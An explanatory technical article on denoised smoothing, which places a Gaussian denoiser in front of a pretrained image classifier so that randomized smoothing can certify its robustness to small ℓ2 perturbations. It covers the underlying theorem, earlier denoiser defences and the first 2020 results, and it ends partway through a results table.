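# Denoised smoothing: putting a denoiser in front of an image classifier to certify its robustness

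## Certified robustness, and why an ordinary classifier cannot get it from noise alone

Denoised smoothing gives an existing image classifier a mathematical guarantee against small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, cleans each copy with a separate model called a denoiser, runs the cleaned copies through the classifier and returns the most frequent label. Salman, Sun and colleagues introduced the method in *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) so that a classifier's owner, or someone who can only use it, could have the guarantee without retraining the classifier. The guarantee comes from an older technique, randomized smoothing, which also adds noise and takes the most frequent label but doesn't use a denoiser.

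### Adversarial examples and two kinds of defence

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Neural networks do this accurately on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can usually make a network switch to a wrong label by changing the photograph too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example.

Proving anything about "slight" changes to an image requires a measure of their size, usually the ℓ2 norm. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, this is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. A change of norm 1.0 can take one pixel value from zero to the maximum, shift 100 values by 25 steps on the 255-step scale, or shift 1,000 values by 8 steps. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, it moves each by about two-thirds of a step. The radii in this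 field mostly lie between 0.25 and 3, so the guarantees concern very faint changes. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees usually produces a change with a much larger norm, so the guarantees do not cover it.

Most defences against adversarial examples are empirical. The best known is adversarial training, in which developers search for adversarial examples while they train the network and add them to the training set. The evidence for such a defence is that the attacks tried so far have failed, but a better attack might succeed. Researchers broke most of the heuristic defences of the 2010s within a few years, using stronger attacks or attacks fitted to the particular defence. A certified defence supplies a radius for a given image, with a proof that no change within that radius can alter the label.

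Early certified defences analysed the network's own layers. Exact methods determine whether a label-changing perturbation exists within a given radius, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that none had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods are "sound but not complete", meaning that their certificates are always correct but they may fail to certify an image that is safe. They scaled further, though in 2019 none could yet handle a network fit for full-size photographs. The gap between verification and randomized smoothing has since narrowed. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, list a 2023 verification method that certifies 35% of test photographs at radius 0.14, against 56% for randomized smoothing, on a somewhat different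 architecture. Verification needs only one pass through the network, but it requires full access to the network's internals, whereas randomized smoothing needs only the network's answers. Users of verification also often have to rework it for new kinds of layer.

### The guarantee

Let f be the base classifier, the function that labels one noisy copy of an image. The smoothed classifier g returns, for an image x, the label that f gives most often when random noise hits x:

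g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The expression N(0, σ²I) means that each pixel value receives an independent draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. This noise is much larger than the attacks. At σ = 0.25 on a 224 × 224 image, it has a norm of about 97, while the certified radii at that noise level stay below 1. An attacker who changes x slightly also shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly. Because the new cloud overlaps the old one, each class's share of the vote can change only slightly.

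How far they can move is the content of the theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved. Two other groups had already proved smaller radii for the same construction. The label of g at x stays the same under every change with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, A, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up, B. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, so Φ(z) is the chance that a random draw from the curve falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability into a distance in standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. If σ = 0.25 and f labels 90% of noisy copies "cat" and 5% "dog", then R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.64), or about 0.37. The radius grows with the noise level and with the top label's lead, and it has no upper limit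 as p_A approaches 1.

The proof considers the worst f that is consistent with what we know about it. A change δ moves the centre of the noise cloud from x to x + δ, and we know only that f returns A for a share p_A of the first cloud. Among all functions that fit this fact, the worst for the defender gives label A to the noisy images that are most common in the first cloud relative to the second, because this leaves A with the smallest share of the second cloud. For two bell-shaped clouds of equal spread, the ratio of the two densities at a point depends only on how far that point lies in the direction of δ. The worst-case region for A is therefore a half-space, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, rules out any worse choice.

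This reduces the problem from 150,528 dimensions to one. Along the direction of δ, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A half-space that contains a share p_A of the first cloud has its boundary at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) beyond x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud closer to that boundary by ‖δ‖, the norm of δ, so A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). With two classes, A keeps its majority as long as this share exceeds one half, which is equivalent to ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With more classes, the worst-case region for B is a second half-space on the opposite side, and B's share rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The radius R is the length of δ at which the two shares are equal.

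The argument holds for any f, whether it is a network of any size, a commercial service behind a web interface, or two models chained together. The bound is the best that anyone can get from the vote shares alone, because for any longer δ the half-space classifier has the same shares and changes its label. Real networks are usually more robust than this worst case. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed classifier of photographs, they found a label-changing perturbation within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the images, and within twice the radius for 53%. Some of the gap between the certified radius and the perturbations found is probably real robustness that the theorem cannot certify, and some may only reflect the limits of that one attack.

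### From a theorem to an algorithm

For a neural network nobody can compute p_A exactly. One can only draw noisy copies and count, and the count then has to yield a statement that holds with known confidence. The certification algorithm in the 2019 paper, which most later work reuses, goes like this:

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, run them through f and take the most frequent label as a guess.
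2. Draw a large number n of fresh copies, typically 10,000 or 100,000, and count how many receive the guessed label.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, a number that lies above the true p_A with probability at most α.
4. If the bound is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound).

Step 2 uses fresh copies because a label that won a sample will tend to look slightly too popular in that same sample. Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard tool for proportions. The bound is the value of p_A at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with probability exactly α. The formula in step 4 is shorter than the theorem's because the algorithm does not estimate the runner-up's probability. It assumes that all the remaining probability belongs to one rival and sets p_B to 1 minus the bound, which reduces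 the two terms to one. In the cat and dog example above, this would lower the radius from 0.37 to 0.32. Cohen and colleagues judged the loss acceptable because the votes that miss the top label mostly go to a single runner-up. A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm, since a label with less than half the vote will almost always lead to an abstention.

If σ = 0.25, n = 10,000, α = 0.001 and 9,900 of the copies receive the guessed label, the observed share is 0.99 and the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.9865. Φ⁻¹(0.9865) is about 2.21, and multiplying by 0.25 gives a radius of 0.55. If the true share were known to be 0.99, the radius would be 0.58, so the uncertainty of the count reduces the radius by about 5%.

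The certificate guarantees that a label is stable, but the label may still be wrong, so the standard measure, certified accuracy at radius r, counts only the test images that receive the correct label and a certified radius of at least r. In use, the system has no access to the untouched original and certifies whatever image arrives, attacked or not. This is enough because distance is symmetric. If the arriving image has a certified radius of 0.55 and the attacker moved it by less than that, the original lies within that radius and has the same label. The theorem applies to g, the result of an infinite vote. With a finite vote, an attacker who stays inside the true radius can still push the vote close to a tie and make the system abstain, which may be all the attacker wants.

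### The cap set by the sample count

Suppose f gives the same label to all n noisy copies. The true p_A might be 1 and the true radius infinite, but n unanimous votes cannot prove this. The best lower bound they support on p_A is α^(1/n), so the largest radius the algorithm can return is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, this gives the following values.

| Noisy copies (n) | Bound on p_A after a unanimous vote | Largest possible radius |
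|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of noisy samples raises the cap on the certified radius by less than the one before. The cap also scales with σ, so four times the noise allows four times the radius, provided the base classifier can still recognise the noisier images.

Certification takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one 2019 graphics card to certify a photograph with 100,000 copies. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculated in *RRISE* that certifying the usual test set of 50,000 photographs at that speed would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. Researchers commonly certify a few hundred of them. Predicting a label without certifying it is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images.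 With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%.

Several groups have tried to reduce the number of samples. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, used confidence sequences, which allow sampling to stop as soon as the count is enough to decide whether an image is robust at a chosen radius, and kept the same statistical guarantee. Methods that save more samples have so far had weaker guarantees. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image in one pass, measure how far its predictions overshoot on held-out images, and subtract a safety margin. This came within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy of ordinary sampling, but the margin is valid for images drawn from the same source as the held-out ones, which excludes images an attacker has altered. Zargarbashi and colleagues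 allow for altered inputs. Their test replaces 1,950 passes with one and certifies 56% of photographs at radius 0.14, where ordinary smoothing certifies 70% (both figures count stable labels, right or wrong). It guarantees only that, on average over many inputs, at most 5% will pass the test even though an attack has flipped their label. A full proof for an individual image therefore still takes thousands of passes in late 2026.

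### Why a classifier trained on clean images fails

Nearly all of this research uses two datasets for evaluation, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as "ship" and "frog", including 10,000 for testing. The version of ImageNet used here has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, usually cropped to 224 × 224 pixels, and its 50,000 validation photographs serve as the test set. Random guessing is correct 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% of the time on ImageNet. The usual base classifiers are residual networks, a common design for image recognition, with 110 layers for CIFAR-10 (ResNet-110) and 50 for ImageNet (ResNet-50).

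The theorem applies to any of these networks as downloaded, but very few of their predictions can be certified. Salman and colleagues ran randomized smoothing on a standard ResNet-50 and could certify 4% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 0% at radius 1.0. The smoothed classifier's clean accuracy, its share of correct labels with no attack, was 12%. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-110 had a certified accuracy of 3% at radius 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 9%, about what guessing would achieve.

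By the formula, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25 requires the base classifier to assign one label to at least Φ(2), or 97.7%, of the noisy copies. At σ = 0.5 a share of 84% is enough, and at σ = 1.0 a share of 69%, but the copies are harder to recognise. There is no particular reason to expect a network trained on clean images to meet any of these thresholds. In so many dimensions, almost all the noisy copies lie far from the original image (hence the norm of 97), and noisy photographs barely overlap with natural ones. Because the network has never had to label such images, its predictions scatter across classes or concentrate on an irrelevant one, and p_A ends up too low for a useful radius, or for any radius.

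Newer architectures have the same problem. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), Lin, Mazumder and colleagues repeated the comparison at σ = 0.5, using a vision transformer for ImageNet, which is a newer design than the residual network. Without training on noise, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 0.2% on ImageNet and 0.8% on CIFAR-10. With such training, ordinary randomized smoothing reached 45.4% and 41.4%. The figures without noise training are even lower than those of 2020, partly because the noise level was higher than is best for this radius, but the gap is so large that the lack of noise training is almost certainly the cause.

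### Retraining on noisy images, and its price

The standard remedy is noise-augmented training. The developer adds fresh Gaussian noise to a training image each time it is used, at the level σ intended for certification, and otherwise trains the classifier as usual. Averaged over the noise, the usual loss is approximately an upper bound on the negative logarithm of the probability that f labels a noisy copy correctly. Reducing the loss therefore tends to raise that probability, which is p_A when A is the correct label. Cohen and colleagues obtained these certified accuracies on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and 100,000 noisy copies per image. The column for radius 0 shows the clean accuracy of the smoothed classifier.

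| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros in the upper rows come from the number of noise samples per image, which limits the certified radius to 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.91 at σ = 0.5, however well the network does. The results come from 500 images, so differences of two or three points are hard to interpret, but the rise from 4% to about half of all images at radius 0.5 is much larger than that.

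On CIFAR-10, training at σ = 0.25 gave a clean accuracy of 77% and certified 42% of images at radius 0.5. Training at σ = 1.0 gave a clean accuracy of 47% and certified 22% of images at radius 1.0. Results at radius 1.0 are better on ImageNet, even though it has a hundred times as many classes, probably partly because its images have a higher resolution. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so an image with twice the width and height can have twice the noise and still be recognizable. The certified radius is proportional to the noise.

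The first column of the table shows that clean accuracy falls from 67% to 44% as the noise level rises. This loss affects every user, even though no one has attacked the great majority of images. The computing time is a smaller drawback. Training one ImageNet classifier took about three days on four graphics cards, but each noise level needs its own classifier because certified accuracy drops when the noise in training differs from the noise in certification. It seems to drop more when the training noise is too weak than when it is too strong. The three rows of the table therefore required three separate networks and roughly nine days of training on that machine.

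Another drawback of noise-augmented training is that it cannot protect a finished classifier without retraining it, even though the theorem holds for any classifier. A company with a well-tested classifier would have to replace it, or keep a second, less accurate one beside it and validate both. A customer who can only send images to someone else's classifier and read the answers cannot retrain it at all. That customer can only leave the classifier as it is and use a denoiser to clean each noisy copy before sending it.

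## 2018 to 2020: how a denoiser came to carry a proof

Researchers were putting image-cleaning models in front of classifiers by 2014, six years before denoised smoothing. They wanted these models to remove the attacker's change from the image, but had no proof that they would. Stronger attacks defeated these defences, some within months. Denoised smoothing instead uses a similar model to remove the Gaussian noise that randomized smoothing adds, which makes a proof possible.

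### Defences that tried to remove the attack

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, to turn adversarial examples back into the originals. Putting it in front of small classifiers of handwritten digits cut their error rate on adversarial examples from nearly 100% to below 10%. An autoencoder trained only to remove Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 did almost as well, with error rates between 5% and 12%. But when they attacked the autoencoder and classifier together as one network, the adversarial examples needed even smaller changes than those made against the classifier alone. For one classifier, the average distortion fell from 0.095 to 0.038. Gu and Rigazio suggested that the autoencoder had blind spots of its own, because its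 training took no account of the classification task.

Three defences from 2017 brought the idea to colour images and full-size photographs. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried cropping and rescaling, storing fewer colour levels, JPEG compression, and two ways of rebuilding the picture. One dropped half of the pixel values at random and reconstructed the simplest image that fitted the rest. The other, quilting, reassembled the picture from a library of a million 5 × 5 patches of clean photographs. Without a defence, attacks on a ResNet-50 nearly always succeeded. Averaging predictions over 30 random crops gave the correct label for 40–60% of attacked images, and the two rebuilding methods gave it for 30–40%. The most that could be expected was 76%.

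In *MagNet* (2017), Meng and Chen left the classifier unchanged, as denoised smoothing later would. Their "detectors" rejected images that looked unlike the training data, and a "reformer", an autoencoder trained only on clean images, moved the rest closer to normal images. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), Liao, Liang and colleagues trained a denoiser on attacked photographs, but judged its output by the classifier's response rather than by its pixels. Against attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255, the denoiser raised the accuracy of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, from 14% to 69%. A closely related version came first among 107 teams in a 2017 defence competition.

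The results for the photographs came from attackers who did not take the cleaner into account, and the protection vanished once attackers did. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reduced accuracy under the strongest of Guo and colleagues' defences to 0%, at the smallest attack size that Guo and colleagues had considered. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, did the same to the guided denoiser, changing each pixel value by at most 4 steps. They applied an existing attack, unmodified, to the denoiser and classifier together.

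Meng and Chen had already found in their own tests that an attacker who knew the reformer's parameters could fool it every time, so they proposed training several autoencoders and choosing one at random for each image. This raised accuracy under attack from 0 to 80%. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained their own autoencoders and found that images that fooled these also fooled the defender's in at least 99% of cases, though the attack required changes about 40–50% larger.

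These defences all failed for much the same reason. A cleaner followed by a classifier is itself a classifier, with adversarial examples of its own. The developer has to finalize the cleaner first, using clean images or known attacks, and the attacker can then search for a change that it handles badly. Carlini and Wagner measured an extreme case in APE-GAN, a similar defence, where cleaning moved the attacked images further from the originals, from an average distance of 4.3 to 5.8.

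### The autoencoder in PixelDP

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) were the first to combine a cleaning model with a proof, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about a database without exposing the people in it. The publisher adds random noise, so changing one record hardly changes the probabilities of the possible outputs. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixel values as the records. Their system, PixelDP, adds noise inside the network, runs the network many times and averages each class's scores.

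At the settings in their experiments, an attack within the chosen radius can multiply the probability of any set of outputs by at most e (about 2.72) and then add at most 0.05. From this they derived a test, which certifies a prediction as safe from such attacks if the top class's average score exceeds e² (about 7.39) times the runner-up's score, plus 0.186. If the top class scores 0.90 and the runner-up 0.05, the top class needs about 0.56, so the prediction passes. If the runner-up scored 0.10 instead, the top class would need about 0.92, and the prediction would fail.

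PixelDP's guarantee was one of the two earlier ones that Cohen and colleagues improved on in 2019, and it is much looser than theirs. For noise of σ = 0.25 on the image and shares of 90% and 5% for the top two classes, it certifies a radius of about 0.12 even with the most favourable choice of its two constants, while the 2019 theorem certifies 0.37.

Post-processing is the property of differential privacy that matters for the history of denoised smoothing. Any computation on the output of a private step keeps the guarantee, as long as it has no other access to the original data. A designer can therefore add the noise early and put any computation after it. Lecuyer and colleagues considered adding the noise to the pixels, after the first layer, deeper in the network, or in a separate autoencoder in front of the classifier. They chose the autoencoder for ImageNet because it was much smaller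 than Inception v3 and let them avoid a full retraining.

They added the noise after the autoencoder's first layer, so they had to constrain that layer during training to stop it from magnifying changes in the image. They then attached Inception v3 and trained it for another 20,000 steps on the output of the autoencoder, which they held fixed. With a design radius of 0.1, the system's accuracy on clean images was 68.3%, compared with 77.5% for the original classifier. The system certified 59% of test images at radius 0.09.

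Salman and colleagues named two differences between this design and their own. Lecuyer and colleagues trained the autoencoder only to reconstruct images, without regard to the classifier, and they fine-tuned the classifier afterwards. The fine-tuning is probably the more important difference, because someone who cannot train the classifier cannot use the method in this form. Lecuyer and colleagues wrote of adding a defence to "unmodified networks", but only the network's structure was unmodified, since fine-tuning changed its weights. Salman and colleagues described the autoencoder as largely a heuristic for speeding up training. That seems a fair account of how PixelDP used it, but the post-processing argument already contained most of the reasoning that denoised smoothing needs.

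### The definition

From here on, f stands for the pretrained classifier that somebody wants to protect, and D for the denoiser, which takes a noisy image and returns an estimate of the original at the same size. The base classifier, which f alone denoted in the formulas for ordinary randomized smoothing, is now the two in sequence. Mathematicians write this as f∘D: apply D first, then f. The smoothed classifier is

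g(x) = argmax_c P[f(D(x + ε)) = c], where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The notation argmax_c means "the class c for which the following quantity is largest". Each noisy copy passes through the denoiser before the classifier labels it. The sampling, counting, confidence bound and radius are the same as in ordinary randomized smoothing.

Salman and colleagues presented denoised smoothing as the first defence that transforms the input and also gives a provable guarantee. PixelDP's autoencoder arguably did both earlier. The claim is more accurate if it is limited to defences that keep the classifier's original weights.

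### Why the guarantee survives

Adding a neural network to a system usually gives attackers another target, as it did with MagNet and the guided denoiser. In denoised smoothing, however, the added network cannot invalidate the certificate.

1. The attacker submits x + δ in place of x, where δ has some norm ‖δ‖.
2. The system adds noise that it draws afterwards. The noisy copy is x + δ + ε, which follows the same bell-shaped distribution as before, with its centre moved from x to x + δ. The attack has had no other effect.
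3. Every possible noisy image z has a label f(D(z)). The denoiser and the classifier thus divide the space of noisy images into regions, one for each class. The developer fixed this division when training ended, and it is the same for x as for x + δ.
4. The share of votes for class A is the probability that a noisy copy lands in A's region. The smoothing theorem bounds how much this probability can fall when the centre moves by ‖δ‖, and the bound holds for a region of any shape.

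The region that f∘D assigns to A may be extremely complicated, but the theorem covers it, so the radius formula applies without change. Cohen and colleagues stated their theorem for "any deterministic or random function", so the denoiser may even use its own random numbers, as long as it draws fresh ones for each copy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) calls it easy to demonstrate that the certification remains valid.

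The noise must be added before the denoiser runs. If a developer cleaned the submitted image first and then added noise, the theorem would give a radius around the cleaned image, but the attacker changes the submitted image. A change of norm 0.1 in the submitted image might move the cleaned image by 1.0 or more, and nobody has a useful bound on this for an ordinary network. The denoiser must also have no access to the image without noise. If it received the original as a second input, the regions in step 3 would shift with the attack and the proof would fail. PixelDP similarly banned connections that bypass the noise layer.

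A poor denoiser therefore reduces accuracy and the certified radius, but it cannot make a certificate false for the pipeline that includes it. At σ = 0.25, ignoring sampling error, the radius is 0.50 if the classifier gives the same label to 97.7% of the denoised copies, 0.25 if it does so for 84%, and 0.06 for 60%. If no label gets more than half, the algorithm abstains.

A denoiser that returned the same grey square for every input would be an exception to the rule that bad denoisers produce small radii. The classifier would then give every noisy copy of every image the same label, so each image would receive the largest radius that the sample count allows. The certificates would all be true, because the label never changes, but they would be useless. Certified accuracy accounts for this by counting only correct labels.

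### What the certificate covers

The guarantee covers the whole pipeline of noise, denoiser, classifier and vote. An attacker who can send images directly to the classifier can fool it as easily as before. The pipeline can also disagree with the classifier on a clean image. If f labels a photograph "tabby cat" but the vote returns "lynx", the certificate applies to "lynx". Certificates do not carry over when a provider updates f, because the update changes the pipeline.

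The defender can publish everything about the system except the random draws. The earlier defences failed once the attacker knew how the cleaner worked, but here the theorem covers every change within the radius, including the one that an attacker with full knowledge of D and f would choose. The noise must stay unpredictable, because the proof depends on the system drawing it independently of the attack. Lecuyer and colleagues noted that an attacker on PixelDP can raise the small chance of a wrong certificate only by submitting the same attacked image many times or by gaining control of the source of randomness. The same applies to denoised smoothing.

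The denoiser's task is also much better defined than before. It removes Gaussian noise, which has a known distribution and a standard deviation that the developer chooses, whereas earlier denoisers had to undo a change that an opponent designed, possibly to exploit the denoiser itself. Anyone with clean images can produce as many training pairs as they like and measure on held-out images how well the denoiser works. Noisy copies of an attacked image differ from noisy copies of the clean image only by a small shift of the centre, which the theorem accounts for. Salman and colleagues thus turned the defence problem into one of image denoising, a field with decades of methods to draw on. They used two existing designs, DnCNN and MemNet, and said that better ones might improve their results.

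### Training the denoiser

The usual way to train a denoiser is to penalise the difference between its output and the original image. This is the MSE objective:

L_MSE = E ‖D(xᵢ + ε) − xᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is a training image, ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 norm, and E denotes the average over the training images and over random draws of the noise. Training adjusts the denoiser's weights to minimize this average. It requires no labels or classifier, so a developer can train the denoiser without knowing which system it will protect. The developer must still choose σ, and Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level.

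A small pixel error is only a means to an end, however. The certified radius depends on how often the classifier gives the cleaned copies the right label, and the MSE objective does not measure that. Salman and colleagues therefore introduced the stability objective:

L_Stab = E ℓ_CE(F(D(xᵢ + ε)), f(xᵢ))

F(·) is the classifier's list of probabilities for the possible labels, and f(xᵢ) is the label it gives to the clean image. The cross-entropy, ℓ_CE, is here the negative logarithm of the probability that F assigns to that label. If the classifier labels the clean photograph "elephant" and gives the noisy copy, once denoised, a 90% probability of being an elephant, the loss is 0.11. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.6. Training therefore pushes the denoiser towards outputs for which the classifier assigns a high probability to the clean image's label.

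Training backpropagates the loss gradient through the classifier into the denoiser, but updates only the denoiser's weights. One can think of f∘D as a single network undergoing ordinary noise-augmented training with f frozen. The training requires white-box access to the classifier, since someone who can only send it images cannot compute the gradient.

The stability objective takes its target from the classifier, so it needs no human labels, but it also preserves the classifier's mistakes. If f calls a clean husky a wolf, the denoiser learns to make f call the denoised husky a wolf too. Salman and colleagues also tried replacing f(xᵢ) with the true label, which could let the denoiser learn to correct some of these mistakes. In their tests on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and commercial services, the two versions performed about equally well, and the stability objective was sometimes slightly ahead.

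Liao and colleagues also judged their guided denoiser by the classifier's response. They minimised the difference between the classifier's internal outputs for the clean image and for the denoised one, and tried true labels as an alternative. But their training images contained known attacks, so the denoiser's success depended on how well those attacks represented future ones. Salman and colleagues applied the same idea to noise that the system itself adds.

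A combined scheme trains the denoiser on the MSE objective until it produces reasonable images, then continues on the stability objective. The reasoning is that a denoiser starting from random weights at first sends the classifier meaningless images, while one that has already learned to denoise starts close to a useful solution. The combined scheme also takes less computation. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues ran 90 passes through the training images on the MSE objective and 20 on the stability objective, compared with 600 for the stability objective alone. On ImageNet they used only the MSE objective and the combined scheme, because stability training from scratch would have taken too much computation.

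### Surrogate classifiers for black-box access

With black-box access, where a customer can only send images and read the answers, the MSE objective still works because it doesn't use the classifier. To get the benefit of the stability objective, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser with surrogate classifiers, which were networks they could inspect that did the same kind of task. The surrogate replaces f in L_Stab, both to label the clean image and to assess the denoised copy. After training, they discarded the surrogate and put the denoiser in front of the real classifier.

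This can work only if different classifiers respond to similar features, and Liao and colleagues had already found some evidence that they do. Without any defence, a residual network was 38.4% accurate under the stronger attacks. A guided denoiser they had trained with Inception v3 raised that to 71.7%, compared with 72.9% for one trained with the residual network itself.

For CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues treated a ResNet-110 as the black box and trained 14 other networks of various designs as surrogates. The number of surrogates mattered a good deal with stability training from scratch, especially at high noise levels, but with the combined scheme one surrogate worked about as well as 14. This is probably because a denoiser without MSE training can learn to produce patterns that its surrogate recognises but other networks may not. Adding surrogates leaves only the patterns that all of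 them recognise. MSE training has a similar effect because the denoiser starts with outputs that resemble real photographs, which any competent classifier can handle.

In the ImageNet experiments, the denoiser for a ResNet-50 was trained with a single surrogate, either a ResNet-18 or a ResNet-34, and the choice made little difference. These are easy conditions for transfer because the three networks have closely related designs and the same training data. A commercial service may differ from the surrogate in design, training images and list of labels, so transfer would probably be less reliable.

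The certificate remains valid even if the surrogate is unsuitable, because certification uses only the real classifier's predictions. If the denoiser works well with the surrogate but not with the real classifier, those predictions agree less often across noisy copies of the image, and the certified radius shrinks or no radius can be certified.

### Why worse-looking images can certify better

Salman and colleagues illustrated the two kinds of denoiser with a photograph of an elephant at σ = 1.0. At this level, the noise has a standard deviation equal to the whole range from black to white, and a person can make out very little. The MSE denoiser returned a fairly natural picture. A denoiser from the combined scheme, with a ResNet-18 for the stability stage, produced strange artefacts but gave higher certified accuracy across the test images.

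The MSE objective is part of the explanation. The output with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the originals that could have produced the noisy image, weighted by their probability. At σ = 1.0 many originals are possible, differing in skin texture or the exact outline of an ear, and their average is smooth. It can look tolerable to a person but still lack the fine detail that a classifier learned to use on sharp photographs. Squared error also weights every pixel equally, so an improvement across a large area of sky may count for more than the few details that distinguish an elephant from a rhinoceros.

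Liao and colleagues had measured a similar mismatch for adversarial changes. A denoiser trained on pixel differences cut the average pixel error of strongly attacked photographs from 0.044 to 0.016, but the classifier's accuracy stayed at about 14%. The remaining error grew from layer to layer of the network, until at the top it was almost as large as for the uncleaned attacked image. They called this "error amplification". Their guided denoiser left the images with more pixel error than the attack had caused, but accuracy rose to 69%. They concluded that it removed some of the attacker's change and added changes of its own that pushed the classifier towards the right label.

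The artefacts in the elephant picture are probably changes of this second kind. The evidence is indirect, because Liao and colleagues studied adversarial changes, and Salman and colleagues compared the pictures by eye without reporting pixel errors. But the two training objectives are similar, and nothing in the stability objective encourages a natural appearance. The application does not require one either, because the cleaned copies go straight to the classifier. Sometimes the denoiser will add features of the wrong class and the pipeline's label will be wrong. This lowers certified accuracy, but the certificate for that label is still true.

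### Other ways of measuring an attack

Everything so far concerns the ℓ2 norm and Gaussian noise. Researchers have proved similar smoothing theorems for other norms, each with a suitable kind of noise. For the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute pixel changes), uniform noise is one option. The argument about f∘D does not depend on the type of noise, so a denoiser trained on the matching noise can go in front of the classifier for these norms too. Salman and colleagues described this extension but did not test it.

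Many attacks, including those on the guided denoiser, limit the ℓ∞ norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. An ℓ2 certificate covers such attacks to some extent, because a change of at most t in each of d values has an ℓ2 norm of at most t√d. For a 224 × 224 colour image and a certified radius of 1.0, the largest t covered is the two-thirds of a step mentioned earlier. The attack that reduced the guided denoiser's accuracy to 0% used up to 4 steps. On an image of that size, this can give an ℓ2 norm of about 6, well beyond the radii that denoised smoothing certifies. PixelDP had the same weakness, and Lecuyer and colleagues concluded that a practical defence against ℓ∞ attacks would need tighter bounds than theirs.

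## 2020: what the first experiments showed

*Black-box Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020), the first version of the paper, tested the method on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and four commercial image services. The denoiser greatly increased the number of images that an ordinary classifier could certify. With white-box access, it came close to noise-augmented training on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it fell well short, and it did worse at larger radii.

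### Four systems on two datasets

On each dataset, Salman and colleagues compared four systems. One applied randomized smoothing directly to an ordinary pretrained classifier. Two put a denoiser in front of that classifier, one trained with black-box access to the classifier and the other with white-box access. The last retrained the classifier on noisy images instead of adding a denoiser, as Cohen and colleagues had done in 2019.

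The classifiers were a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers for ImageNet. The main denoiser was DnCNN, a plain stack of convolutional layers that estimates the noise and subtracts it from the image. The CIFAR-10 experiments also used MemNet, a deeper design that carries the output of early layers forward to later ones. Certification used 10,000 noisy copies of each image, which caps the certified radius at about 3.2 times the noise level.

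The table gives certified accuracy for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet and the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. The figure in brackets is the clean accuracy of the smoothed classifier that achieved it.

| System | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** | | | | | | |
| No denoiser | 32% (49) | 4% (12) | 2% (12) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| Denoiser, black-box | 48% (69) | 31% (56) | 19% (56) | 12% (34) | 7% (34) | 4% (30) |
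| Denoiser, white-box | 50% (67) | 33% (60) | 20% (60) | 14% (38) | 11% (38) | 6% (38) |
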